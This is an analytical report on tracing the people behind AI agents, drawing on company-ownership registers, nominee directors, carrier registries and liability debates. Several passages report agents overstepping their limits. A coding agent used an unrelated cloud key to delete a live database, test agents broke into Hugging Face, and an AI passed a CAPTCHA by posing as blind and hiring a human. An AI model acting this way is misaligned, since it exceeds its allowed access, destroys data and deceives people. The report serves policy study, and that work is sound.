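The FCC also keeps a register of the carriers themselves, the Robocall Mitigation Database. A carrier must file details of its business and its plan for preventing illegal robocalls before other American carriers can accept its calls. This gives carriers an incentive to file that ownership registers lack, because a carrier without an entry can't do business. It also gives dishonest carriers a reason to file something, true or not. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of proposals from July, reports more than 11,000 filings and acknowledges that bad actors can enter the database and return after the FCC removes them.

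The penalties for bad filings have gone up. Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026) lists a base fine of $10,000 for false or inaccurate information and $1,000 for failing to update it on time. The new fines took effect on 5 February, according to the FCC (2026). Carriers must also recertify their filings every year.

Removal from the database is the heavier sanction. In one earlier round, the FCC ordered 2,411 carriers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. It then removed 185 of them and, later in the same month, more than 1,200 others, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC removes more than 1200 providers from robocall mitigation database*. Sandberg (2026) reports in *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers!* that on 2 September 2026 the FCC removed another 14 carriers that had not corrected their filings after a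 warning, and that other carriers had two days to start blocking calls from those 14. These removals mostly punish carriers that left visible faults uncorrected, and a carrier whose filing is complete and plausible but false is much harder to catch.

In May 2026 the FCC therefore proposed that carriers investigate one another before accepting each other's traffic. A carrier would have to collect and verify the names of everyone who owns 10% or more of the other carrier, copies of identity documents for its owners and managers, and the address of a real place of business. The FCC's reason for making these checks stricter than those on ordinary customers is practical, since there are far fewer carriers to check. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April, while the country had 471 million telephone connections. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, because there are far fewer companies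 that host models than there are operators.

### Which firms could check an agent's operator?

A model vendor is in much the same position as a telephone carrier, because it earns money from each call its customers' agents make and the harm usually falls on someone else. But vendors can have their own reasons to find out who their customers are. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. To apply this rule to a firm in Singapore that opens an account, Anthropic has to know who owns the firm and who owns its owners, which banks find difficult to establish about their own customers.

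In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around its restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models. The companies could use these answers to train their own models. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

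Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. So a vendor with enough data and a strong motive can sometimes work out who is behind an account even when the customer file is false. But these operations were very large, and they harmed Anthropic. An account that had sent a few emails to a camera shop would leave far less to analyse, and Anthropic would have much less reason to try.

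Resellers are a harder problem because if the lens fraudster had bought access through one, the vendor's file would name the reseller, not the fraudster. Similarly, an A grade may refer to a telephone company that resells its service. A vendor could require resellers to identify their customers and share the details on request. It would then need to test whether they did, perhaps by having staff pose as customers, as Findley and colleagues did with formation agents.

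Cloud hosts matter because an operator can rent a computer from one and run an open-weight model on it without involving a model vendor. American officials have been working on customer identity checks for cloud hosts since January 2021, when the president ordered the Commerce Department to write rules. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The proposal was a response to foreign hackers, so it left out American customers. If the lens fraudster were American, a cloud host could comply fully and still know only a card number.

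Payment firms are the only companies in this group that already have a general duty to run KYC checks. A vendor that accepts only cards or bank transfers benefits from those checks at no extra cost, because an investigator can follow the payment to a bank. But the bank's file describes whoever paid, who may be the reseller.

An operator who wants to stay hidden needs only one company that doesn't check. When 10% of approaches to formation agents produced an anonymous company, a customer had to send about ten emails to get one. An AI agent could write to every hosting company in the world in an afternoon. Raising the average standard of checks would do little to stop this, so lax companies would have to face consequences. In the telephone system, other carriers must refuse calls from lax carriers. Websites and payment services could similarly refuse agents from hosts that don't check their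 customers, provided that an agent's credential showed which host it came from.

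## How do nominees get past identity checks?

An operator who can't find a company with lax checks can have someone else take the identity check for them. Better checks can stop some kinds of nominee, depending on whether the person named on the papers exists and takes part.

FATF describes a wide range of nominees. At the lawful end, a bank holds shares in its own name for clients, or a group of shareholders sends a director to represent them on a board. At the other end, a nominee who knows nothing about the company sells their signature, which FATF calls a "signature for sale". A private agreement, often a power of attorney, leaves the real owner in control, and some nominees sign an undated resignation letter so that the owner can dismiss them at any time. Many nominees have no written agreement. They may be relatives, friends or employees of the owner, or people short of money who sign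 for a bogus company and then continue under threat.

| Person on the papers | Is the person real, and do they take part? | Can an identity check catch the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional nominee who declares the role | Yes | No, but there is little to catch if the papers also name whoever gives the instructions |
| Undeclared front person, such as a relative | Yes | No |
| Paid or coerced stranger | Yes, perhaps unwillingly | No |
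| Victim of identity theft | Real, but takes no part | Yes, if it compares the applicant's live face with a trusted photograph |
| Invented person | Not real | Yes, if it looks the person up in an official record |

Nominees pass identity checks because they give their real identities and lie only about running the company. Someone who interviewed a coerced nominee alone might notice that something was wrong, but would then be checking who controls the company rather than the nominee's identity.

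### A soldier's company in Singapore

*Jail for man who had firm opened in his name* (Alkhatib, 2026) describes, from court documents, how a soldier in Singapore became the sole director and shareholder of a company he didn't run. In January 2022, a woman who called herself Judy contacted him on Telegram and promised him S$10,000 over two months if he helped her set up a firm to sell watches from China. On her instructions, he sent a man he didn't know the login details for his Singpass account, the digital identity people in Singapore use for government services.

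In February he had a video call with an employee of a company formation agent. She asked him to hold up his identity card and took a screenshot. Judy and others had told him what to say, and he convinced the employee that the company was for his own use. He paid the S$650 fee from his own bank account. The next day he learned that the company had been formed.

The employee had seen a live person with a genuine card, and the payment came from an account in the same name. Only what he told her about the company's purpose was false, and she had no easy way to disprove it.

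Over three days in March, a romance scam victim in Germany and her own company sent US$274,945 to the company's bank account. The soldier said he tried to contact Judy when he discovered large sums leaving the account soon after they arrived, but he could not find her on Telegram after 16 March. The bank closed the account in April. The victim went to the police in July 2022, and the soldier was arrested three years later. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 11 months in prison and banned him from running companies for five years after his release. His lawyer said the soldier had never been paid.

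The victim's complaint, not the identity checks, exposed the soldier. Her money had gone to the account of a company whose only director was the soldier, so it could be traced to a named person. Beyond him, the trail led only to Judy, a Telegram contact with a Malaysian phone number. More than four years after the fraud, the court documents still had no other name for Judy.

### What countries have tried

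FATF's global standard requires countries to adopt at least one of three measures against the misuse of nominees. They can make nominees declare their status and name the person who instructs them, they can license nominees, or they can ban nominee arrangements and enforce the ban. FATF suggests that public registers mark declared nominees with a label or an asterisk.

Declarations work for professionals who have no reason to hide their role. But the soldier would have had to declare that he was acting for Judy, which would have defeated her purpose. A ban has a similar weakness, because a brother or a friend can stand in without using any legal form that a government could abolish. FATF accepts that preventive rules are hard to apply to informal nominees and wants countries to rely more on penalties for false declarations. A false declaration can also serve as evidence. Prosecutors who can't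 prove that a front person knew about a fraud may still be able to prove that the person lied about who owned the company.

A licence gives nominees something to lose, and FATF lets countries rely on the existing regulation of professions such as law. But professional status is little safeguard by itself. Zheng Jia, the defendant in Singapore Courts' *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia*, was a chartered accountant who set up Singapore companies for foreign clients and served as their local director. He had formed or directed 384 companies, according to Comsure's *Singapore judges say that bad actors silent directors will be jailed*, and charged S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year for his services. He also paid a second person, who became a director of 186 companies. Zheng knew nothing about his companies' business, and in 2020 some of them received money from scams.

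A lower court fined Zheng S$8,500, about the annual fees he charged six to nine companies. On appeal in 2025, the High Court replaced the fines with ten months in prison, as Legal Wires reports. The High Court also made prison the default punishment for nominee directors who fail to supervise their companies with reasonable diligence, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Revised sentencing framework sets imprisonment as default punishment for nominee directors*.

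Singapore has since jailed people who organise nominees, too. *Jail for ex-directors of corporate service provider who incorporated 109 firms* (Soh, 2025) reports that two former directors of a company formation agent were each jailed for ten months. The two had deliberately kept their nominee directors ignorant of what the companies did. Of the 109 companies they set up this way, 16 received more than US$14.6 million from fraud victims in several countries, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Former directors of corporate service provider jailed for Companies Act offences* (2025).

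It is too early to say whether these sentences deter anyone. The soldier agreed to help Judy three years before the High Court's ruling, so his case doesn't show whether they do. Penalties also tend to fall on the person named on the papers, because the police can find that person. Gräsberg (2026) reports in *Utsåg sin bror till ensam styrelseledamot* that a Swedish court convicted the man behind a company, who had made his brother its only board member. But he was related to the front person, and a court can't punish someone like Judy until investigators find her. In Britain, The Insolvency Service's first prosecutions over the new identity checks would not have applied to a front person who took the check on time.

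Banks' discrepancy reports can miss a front person too. The Tax Justice Network points out that a criminal who tells the bank and the register the same lie creates no discrepancy. In the soldier's case, the bank and the register would presumably both have had his name.

A search for people linked to implausibly many firms doesn't depend on anyone telling the truth about who controls them. Any such search would have flagged Zheng, with 384 companies. It would also have flagged a nominee director of 91 companies whom a Singapore court convicted in August 2025, according to *Prosecution of cases in the State Courts* by ACRA, the country's company regulator. The 14 charges against her concerned duties such as holding annual meetings, not the concealment of an owner. A high count doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a professional may lawfully serve many companies, but it can be a good lead. About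 one in seven of the 109 companies in the formation agent's scheme received money from fraud, so an investigator who had noticed the cluster early would not have had to check many companies to find one that did.

Investigators can search for shared addresses in the same way, as Global Witness did when it found the Leeds business centre. Searches for people work only if the register can recognise the same person in different entries. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts* recommends designing registers to do this. These searches would also have missed the soldier if he was the director of only one company.

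Evidence that these measures reduce abuse is thin. *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (FATF, 2023) reports that FATF's inspections found countries that combined information from several sources, such as companies and registers, prevented the misuse of companies more effectively than countries that relied on one. Those countries may also have better police and regulators, so the comparison doesn't show how much combining sources helped. It also covers the misuse of companies in general, not the use of nominees specifically.

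### Straw principals

He and colleagues expect the same problem in China's agent identity system, in which one state body verifies people and another links agents to them. The adversaries they list include people who pay or coerce a real person to link agents in that person's name, or who use a stolen identity.

Suppose the student in the lens fraud links the fraudster's agent to their own identity. The state has verified that the student is a real person, the registry has signed a record tying the student to the agent's public key, and the signature on the order matches that key. Every cryptographic check passes. An authority that traces the order will reach the student, which is the correct answer "by the system's own lights", as He and colleagues put it, even though the student didn't run the agent.

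The system also aims to stop anyone from linking an agent to a person who never authorised it. That protects people against forgery, but it doesn't help a straw principal, who did go through the procedure. It could even make things harder for the student, who would have to persuade a court that sound cryptographic evidence pointed to the wrong person.

He and colleagues concede that finding the responsible party may take a further investigation outside the system. They write that every scheme that requires real names has produced a black market in verified accounts. They cite only two studies, from 2013 and 2016, which is limited evidence for a claim about every scheme, but the soldier who handed over his Singpass login shows how little such a deal requires. Their paper came out before the system's public launch, so it has no figures on how many straw principals the system attracts.

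### The price of one more agent

China's system checks a person's identity and face only once, so linking another agent just requires registering its public key. He and colleagues say that this step confirms the person's continuing consent. But if a straw principal has handed over their login and device, the operator could presumably register the key for them.

This makes straw principals much cheaper to use. Let *R* be the cost of recruiting one and *c* the cost of linking one agent. An operator with *n* agents pays an average of *R*/*n* + *c* for each. Suppose *R* is the S$10,000 that Judy promised and *c* is S$1 worth of effort. The table compares this with a scheme that repeats the face check for every agent, assuming the straw principal charges S$50 per check.

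| Agents linked to one straw principal | Cost per agent, one check per person | Cost per agent, one check per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S$10,001 | S$10,051 |
| 100 | S$101 | S$151 |
| 10,000 | S$2 | S$52 |

If each person is checked only once, every agent after the first costs just S$1. Repeating the check for each agent raises that to S$51 and gives the straw principal, who has to keep cooperating, more chances to back out. But honest users would bear the same burden, and a retailer with 1,000 agents would need someone to sit through 1,000 face checks. Repeated checks also might not cover sub-agents, since those can inherit a parent's link.

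Company law has a milder form of the same weakness. Zheng needed only one identity to become a director of hundreds of companies, but someone still had to register each company, and he had to open bank accounts for them. These steps leave records with several institutions and take much longer than an operator would need to link an agent.

Checking each person only once does help investigators in one way, because all of a person's agents share a hidden reference number. The registry can tell that the agents belong to the same person without knowing who that person is. He et al. consider this a privacy drawback, because the registry could build a profile of everything those agents do. But the same information could reveal that one student had linked 5,000 agents, much as searching a company register could reveal Zheng.

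The registry could then block the student, though only after a formal request from an authorised government agency. He and colleagues do not settle whether this would cancel the student's existing credentials or only prevent new links. If it cancelled them all, an operator who had put thousands of agents in one name could lose them at once, and so would have a reason to recruit more people. The speed of the block would also matter, because the scam victim in Germany took almost four months to go to the police, long enough for an agent to defraud many camera shops.

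Shops and platforms can't do the blocking themselves because they never learn who is behind an agent. If a shop bans one of the student's agents, the student can link another, and the shop will see a newcomer with no history.

### Invented people

Generative AI could increase the number of nominees who don't exist. Open Ownership warns that it makes documents much easier to forge and might even defeat facial recognition. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Knobel describes how someone could pair an invented name with a fabricated passport image. He sees the greatest danger where people can both form a company and open its bank account online. The Tax Justice Network argued in May 2025 that a company with an invented nominee is not very different from one with an ordinary nominee, since a human still controls it. In its view, the open question is whether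 registries and banks can detect an entirely fake nominee.

None of these warnings includes a count of the invented people who have passed an identity check. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but opening an account with a model vendor may not require a passport or a face check, so that figure can't serve as the count.

How much AI weakens an identity check will probably depend on what the check compares. A formation agent who looks only at a picture of a passport and a face on a video call, as in the soldier's case, could now be shown artificial versions of both. But AI can't add a person to a government's records. An agent who looks the applicant up in those records, or reads the digitally signed chip in a modern passport, should still catch someone who doesn't exist.

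Where such checks are normal, AI may be more useful for impersonating real people, whose records are genuine. The impostor then has to imitate the victim's face well enough to pass the face check. He and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese system's protection against straw principals depends entirely on the initial face check and the accompanying test that the applicant is a live person. Someone who passed both once with a stolen identity could then use it for any number of agents.

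In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes suspending online company formation until there is a reliable way to tell real video from fake. Founders would instead prove in person that they are human, for example at a police station or a bank, and countries could also require a licensed professional to confirm it. He wants the check repeated whenever a company changes hands, because otherwise someone could buy a ready-made company to avoid it. This would make forming a company much less convenient. EU law requires member states to let people form at least some private companies online, and in Estonia it takes less than two hours. Open Ownership is more cautious, mentioning checks in person as one option, possibly through outside professionals, and noting that they cost more. It also advises registries to follow wider work on identity verification rather than try to solve the problem alone.

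In-person checks would stop most invented people, but they would not have stopped the soldier, who could have gone to a police station with his own identity card. Knobel notes that an AI agent could remotely hire a nominee to appear on its behalf. The police would then at least have someone to question, and the soldier was able to describe how Judy had recruited him. An operator who could no longer invent people would have to recruit real ones and pay more for each identity. If a scheme checks each person only once, one recruit could be enough for thousands of agents.

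## Where should a trace end when control passes through many layers?

A person can control a company and still fall below the ownership threshold, without using a nominee or lying. Suppose Maria holds 60% of company A, A holds 60% of company B, and B holds 60% of company C. Her share of C and its profits is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, which is below the usual threshold of 25%. But Maria can outvote everyone else in A, so she decides how A votes in B, and through B she can take every decision in C that needs a simple majority.

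An investigator who multiplied the stakes would conclude that Maria was not a beneficial owner, while one who looked for a majority owner at each layer would find her. FATF's definition includes Maria because it covers anyone who ultimately owns or controls a company, but a company that writes its own register entry can easily multiply the stakes and leave her out. Extra layers make the percentage even less informative. With 51% at each of five layers, Maria would own only 3.5% of the last company and still control it.

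Small stakes can also add up. Someone who holds 15% of a company directly and another 15% through a firm they own outright has 30%, but the shareholder list shows two holders with 15% each. Knobel therefore argues that investigators can't rule out a minority shareholder until they know who owns every company in between.

### Companies with no owner above the threshold

When five people hold 20% each, any three can outvote the other two, so no one person is in control unless some have agreed to vote together or hold their shares for somebody else. Knobel warns that people can spread shares among more than four holders to hide who is in control. He wants authorities to treat such companies as high-risk and investigate every shareholder. That would uncover some deliberate splitting, but many of the companies affected would probably be ordinary firms owned by a few friends or relatives.

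A very small stake can be decisive. In another of Knobel's examples, two shareholders with 49.5% each are in dispute and a third person holds the remaining 1%. Whichever side the third person supports wins with 50.5% of the votes. The third person's control lasts only as long as the dispute, because the two large shareholders could settle at any time and outvote the small one by 99 to 1.

The Tax Justice Network gives an example in which no shareholder is human. John sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B, so each company owns the other. Global Witness found hundreds of British companies in such rings.

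Arithmetic can't identify the owner when companies A and B wholly own each other. If *a* and *b* are John's shares of A and B, we can derive only that *a* = *b*, which holds for any value. If John instead keeps 10% of A and transfers the other 90% to B, which A still wholly owns, then *a* = 0.1 + 0.9*b* and *b* = *a*, so *a* = 1. John is ultimately entitled to everything in both companies because no other human has a claim, but the shareholder list shows him with 10% of A. The Tax Justice Network's solution is to ignore the shares and look at behaviour. John probably still manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the key decisions, which makes him the beneficial owner.

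### The layers behind an agent

Agents can have as many layers as companies. Suppose the lens fraudster had rented a ready-made purchasing assistant instead of setting up an agent. The task might then pass through five parties:

1. The user tells the assistant to obtain lenses.
2. An application company runs the assistant, using its own account with a model vendor.
3. The main agent plans the purchase and divides up the work.
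4. A sub-agent writes to camera shops.
5. An outside tool, in this case a commercial email service, sends the messages.

The shop has to work through this list from the bottom, going from the email to the service that sent it, then to the sub-agent, the main agent, the application company, and finally the user.

In a chain of companies, an investigator can look up what percentage each layer owns of the next. An agent passes on a task and some permissions, which don't show how much each party decided. The user might have dictated the forged bank confirmation word for word, or the sub-agent might have come up with it alone while trying to close the order. To find out, an investigator needs the instructions that passed between the layers as well as the names of the parties.

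A chain can also fork. In Arbel and colleagues' story of the household assistant, one of the agents appears to have taken instructions from the household's device and from an outside network-mapping service. They suggest the real culprit could be a stranger whose agents laid a trap for the household's innocent agents. An investigator who followed only the household's instructions would reach only the homeowner, who had tapped "Yes" to an offer of faster internet.

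### Shared keys and resellers

Suppose the application company gives all its sub-agents the same key to the email service. The service can tell the police which company's key sent the message, but not which sub-agent used it or for which customer. If 3,000 customers were using the assistant that afternoon, any of them could be responsible. The application company might be able to identify the sub-agent and customer by matching times in its own logs, if it kept them. A separate key for each task would make this guesswork unnecessary.

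Sometimes an agent uses a key that nobody meant it to have. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it. It found a key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. A log that recorded only the key would show a valid request from PocketOS, with nothing to distinguish the agent from an employee.

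If a reseller holds the account with the model vendor, the trace breaks further up. Even if the vendor finds the session that produced the email, only the reseller can say whose session it was, and it may have kept no record. In the lens example, a reseller would add another link between the main agent and the application company, and the police would need answers from one more firm.

### How reliability falls with each link

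A trace succeeds only if every link in it holds. If each of *n* links holds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the trace succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. The five-link trace in the example would succeed 77% of the time if each link were 95% reliable, and 59% of the time if each were 90% reliable.

| Number of links | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
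| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |

For a trace through five links to succeed 90% of the time, each link would have to be about 98% reliable. One unreliable link can also limit how much improving the others helps. If four links are 99% reliable and the fifth is 50% reliable, the trace succeeds 48% of the time, and making the other four perfect would raise that only to 50%.

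The links are rarely independent. The application company might record the main agent, the sub-agents and the customer in one database, so three of the five links would hold or fail together. If the database and the other two links are each 95% reliable, the trace has an 86% chance of success. But a fraudster can look for the tool or reseller with the worst records, so an average over all agents, most of them honest, would overstate the chance of tracing a harmful one.

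A second source of evidence makes a trace much more likely to succeed. If investigators have two independent records for every link, and each record is 90% reliable, a link fails only when both records fail, which happens 1% of the time. The whole trace then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 59%. A card payment to the application company would provide a second source of evidence, since it leads from the company to whoever paid without passing through any agent.

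These calculations treat every failure as a gap. A link can also fail by pointing to the wrong party, as happens with a borrowed key, and investigators may then finish the trace without noticing the error.

### Ownership, control and benefit

Even with perfect records, investigators need a rule for where to stop. They could stop at whoever owns, controls, or benefits from the company or account, but these are often different people.

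| Case | Who owns? | Who controls? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's chain of companies | Maria holds 21.6% of the last one, below the threshold | Maria | Maria and the other shareholders |
| Five equal shareholders | Nobody above the threshold | No single person, unless some vote together | All five |
| John's two companies | No human on either list | John | Probably John |
| Lens fraud through the student's account | The student, on paper | The fraudster | The fraudster, and the student for a fee |
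| The agent that attacked Shambaugh | An anonymous operator | The operator, the agent or both | Nobody, financially |

Ownership is the easiest to check because it leaves documents, which also makes it the easiest to arrange for show. Control is closest to what a victim usually wants to know. Arbel and colleagues say the law must connect an AI's actions to the humans most able to control them, since those people can prevent the next incident. But control may leave no documents, and several parties can each have some control over an agent. In the purchasing assistant example, the user sets the task, the application company can change the assistant's standing instructions or switch it off, and the model vendor can suspend the account.

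One workable rule would be to follow the instructions upwards to someone who gave them without acting on anyone else's. In the lens fraud, the trace would end with the fraudster, because the student gave no instructions and the application company was carrying out a customer's order. This rule suits the police better than the shop. If the shop only wants its $40,000 back, it could stop sooner, at the first party that is legally liable and can afford to pay.

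### Companies that an AI runs

Following instructions upwards works only if there is a human at the top who gave meaningful ones. The Tax Justice Network sets out four ways in which AI could be involved in a company:

- A human runs the company and uses AI to invent the person named on its papers, who is in effect a nominee.
- A human runs the company, but AI handles the whole process of setting it up, from the name to the country. Someone could produce companies in bulk this way, much as some firms already do in order to sell them ready-made, and the Tax Justice Network would regulate both in the same way.
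- A human registers the company and leaves an AI to run it.
- An AI registers the company and runs it, with no human involved.

As long as a human remains in control, how much of the paperwork AI did makes little difference to the trace. Countries could also try to keep AI from registering companies by using the tests websites use to tell humans from software, but these are a weak barrier. In ACAMS Today, Knobel mentions an AI that got past one by pretending to be blind and hiring a human to solve it.

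A company run by an AI, rather than by ordinary automation, is a harder case. In the Tax Justice Network's example of ordinary automation, a program buys gold below one price and sells it above another, and whoever chose the prices still controls the company. The control test fails only when the AI makes decisions with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers can't reliably predict or explain. A founder with no technical background who simply pays for such a system has no real influence over what the company does, but the law could still treat them as the beneficial owner because they hold the shares.

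If the AI also registers the company, there may be no shares through which to trace an owner. Someone might ask an open-source AI to make money, and the AI might decide by itself to form a company. In ACAMS Today, Knobel imagines an even weaker connection, in which someone asks an AI to design the most appealing shoe. The AI decides to test the shoes' appeal by selling them, and sets up a company to do it. The person who asked for the design neither owns nor controls the company and may not know it exists.

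### Counting everyone who benefits

The Tax Justice Network proposes widening the definition of a beneficial owner to include any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. It reasons that as long as people set up AI-run companies for their own advantage, someone will try to collect the profits. Colombia's definition already includes the right to receive dividends. To apply the wider test, a register would need more than a passport and might have to collect details of the company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments.

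The proposal would work well for several of the cases above. It would include Maria despite her 21.6%, and all five equal shareholders. It would also give investigators a reason to ask where the lenses went, which is often the most useful question in a fraud. A nominee who passes on every dividend would be harder to mistake for the owner if the register showed the payments.

But many people benefit from a company without having a say in it, including employees, lenders and suppliers, such as the vendor that sells it computing power. A legislator would have to exclude most of them, perhaps by counting only people who receive more than a certain share of the profits. Owners could then split the profits to stay below that share, as they now split shareholdings.

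The consequences are more serious if people who benefit also become liable, as the Tax Justice Network suggests they might. Suppose an AI-run company defrauds camera shops and sends part of the proceeds to a stranger who has never heard of it. A court could reasonably order the stranger, who has benefited, to return the money, but making them liable for all the company's debts would be unjust. Knobel's separate plan to make each person liable in proportion to their stake would reduce this injustice but not remove it.

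The test also fails to identify anyone if no human profits, as might happen if an AI-run company spent everything it earned on more computing power. Many harms have nothing to do with money. Nobody is known to have earned anything from the blog post about Shambaugh, and OpenAI's test agents were not trying to enrich anyone when they broke into Hugging Face. Payments are valuable evidence of who is behind an agent, but a scheme that relied on them alone would miss some of the cases that worry people most.

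In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes instead that every company be required to have at least one human who is liable for it, preferably one who lives in the country where it is registered. This would also deal with circular ownership, since John could not leave both companies without a human. The responsible person is appointed rather than searched for, which guarantees that the trace ends at someone. But that person might be a nominee who has no idea what the AI is doing.

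Knobel's main reason for insisting on a human is that no punishment would deter an AI, which can't go to jail. Arbel and colleagues argue instead that the threat of losing money and computing power could influence an AI, because it needs both for almost any goal. This is partly why they would have AIs act through algorithmic corporations. Their argument holds only if the AI has fairly stable goals. An AI that started selling shoes because of a single request might have no plans for the money a court could threaten to take.

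### Developer, operator or user?

Most agents today have several people and companies behind them, and a complete trace may produce a list of them. The developer built the model, the operator deployed the agent, and the user gave it a task. UK regulators call this the "many hands problem". Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that a March 2026 paper by the regulators' joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), divides responsibility among three kinds of firm. The firm that provides the model should monitor it and be able to intervene in an emergency. The firm that builds a system on the model should adapt those controls to the system's purpose, and the business that deploys the system should oversee it in use.

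This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves open who is liable when all three did part of their job. If the purchasing assistant forged a bank confirmation, the developer could say that the application company removed a safeguard, the application company could blame the model, and an honest user could say that neither company had warned them. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's own concession that interactions among agents and "cascading errors may make it harder to establish responsibility".

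Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, was blunter in remarks on 25 September 2026, which Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks that talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability for outcomes they caused. He wants to apply existing consumer protection and product liability law before considering new powers. Days later, news reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI safety.

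Ferguson's comparison is persuasive if the user ordered the fraud. It is less helpful when an agent does something nobody told it to do, and it doesn't settle whether the tool's maker or its user should be held responsible. His record suggests some sympathy for makers. In 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement that penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he objected to punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose product. The FTC cancelled the settlement the following year. The two positions are compatible, since OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face. But they leave it uncertain whether a developer is liable for an agent that someone else runs.

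Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs showing who authorised each task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. No FTC rule requires such logs yet, but a company without them would struggle to show that it had been careful. The same logs would supply several of the links the camera shop needs.

### The UK Information Commission

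The Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator (still generally known as the ICO), took a similar position on 8 October 2026, when its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. The ICO had already said in January that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems.

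Responsibility can fall on several organisations at once, and data protection law sorts them by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. These roles are hard to assign when an agent chooses its own tools. If a sub-agent chooses to send a customer's address to an outside service, it isn't obvious whether the user, the application company or the service decided how to use the address.

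The ICO is still working this out. On the same day in October it opened a call for evidence, which ran until 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the call is not binding, but that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The call contains 30 requests for evidence, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). In one, the ICO asks how organisations record an agent's identity alongside each of its actions, in logs that reveal any tampering. In another, it asks what developers should tell the businesses that deploy their agents, so that those businesses can work out who is a controller and who is a processor.

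If the eventual code required such logs, investigators could more often tell which sub-agent sent an email and on whose behalf. But the ICO's powers concern personal data, and the camera shop's complaint is that nobody paid for the $40,000 worth of lenses it shipped. Other regulators' powers are more relevant to that complaint. On 30 October, the ICO and the regulators for competition, finance and communications published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators set out what they expect of firms that sell such agents (DRCF, 2026).

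### Harm for which nobody is liable

Critics doubt that existing law covers everything these regulators want it to, and their best example is hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who gains access "intentionally".

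If three people's agents broke into the same company, a trace could identify all three people with certainty, and prosecutors might still be able to charge only one of them. That might be the person who told the agent to break in and plainly had the intent. The second might have asked only for a faster internet connection, and the third might have been running a security test and believed that the agent couldn't reach the outside world. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears existing law may hold nobody liable when an agent does what would count as a crime if a person did it. Stanciuc notes that it is also unclear whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it.

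The gap is narrower than Weil's remark may suggest, because consumer protection law doesn't depend on intent in the same way, and a victim can often sue for carelessness. But the victim then has to show what a careful person would have done, which is difficult when an agent behaves in a way its operator couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the essential liability gaps particularly concern AI model developers.

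American politicians have offered several answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner instead wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they serve first. That duty would protect the user of a purchasing assistant more than the shops it deals with.

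The choice among these rules affects how far a trace has to go. To prove intent, investigators must reach a human and recover what that person told the agent. To prove carelessness, they can stop at a company, but they need its records of the precautions it took. If developers were liable regardless of care, a victim would only have to show which model the agent used and that the model caused the harm. A watermark might be enough to identify the model without checking customer records.

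A trace that ended at the model's developer would be the shortest, and probably the most lucrative for the camera shop, since a large developer can easily pay $40,000. It would work less well for open-weight models, whose developers may be small and can't supervise the people who download them. It also wouldn't stop the fraudster, who would still have the lenses and could rent another assistant the next day.

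## What happens when a trace crosses a border?

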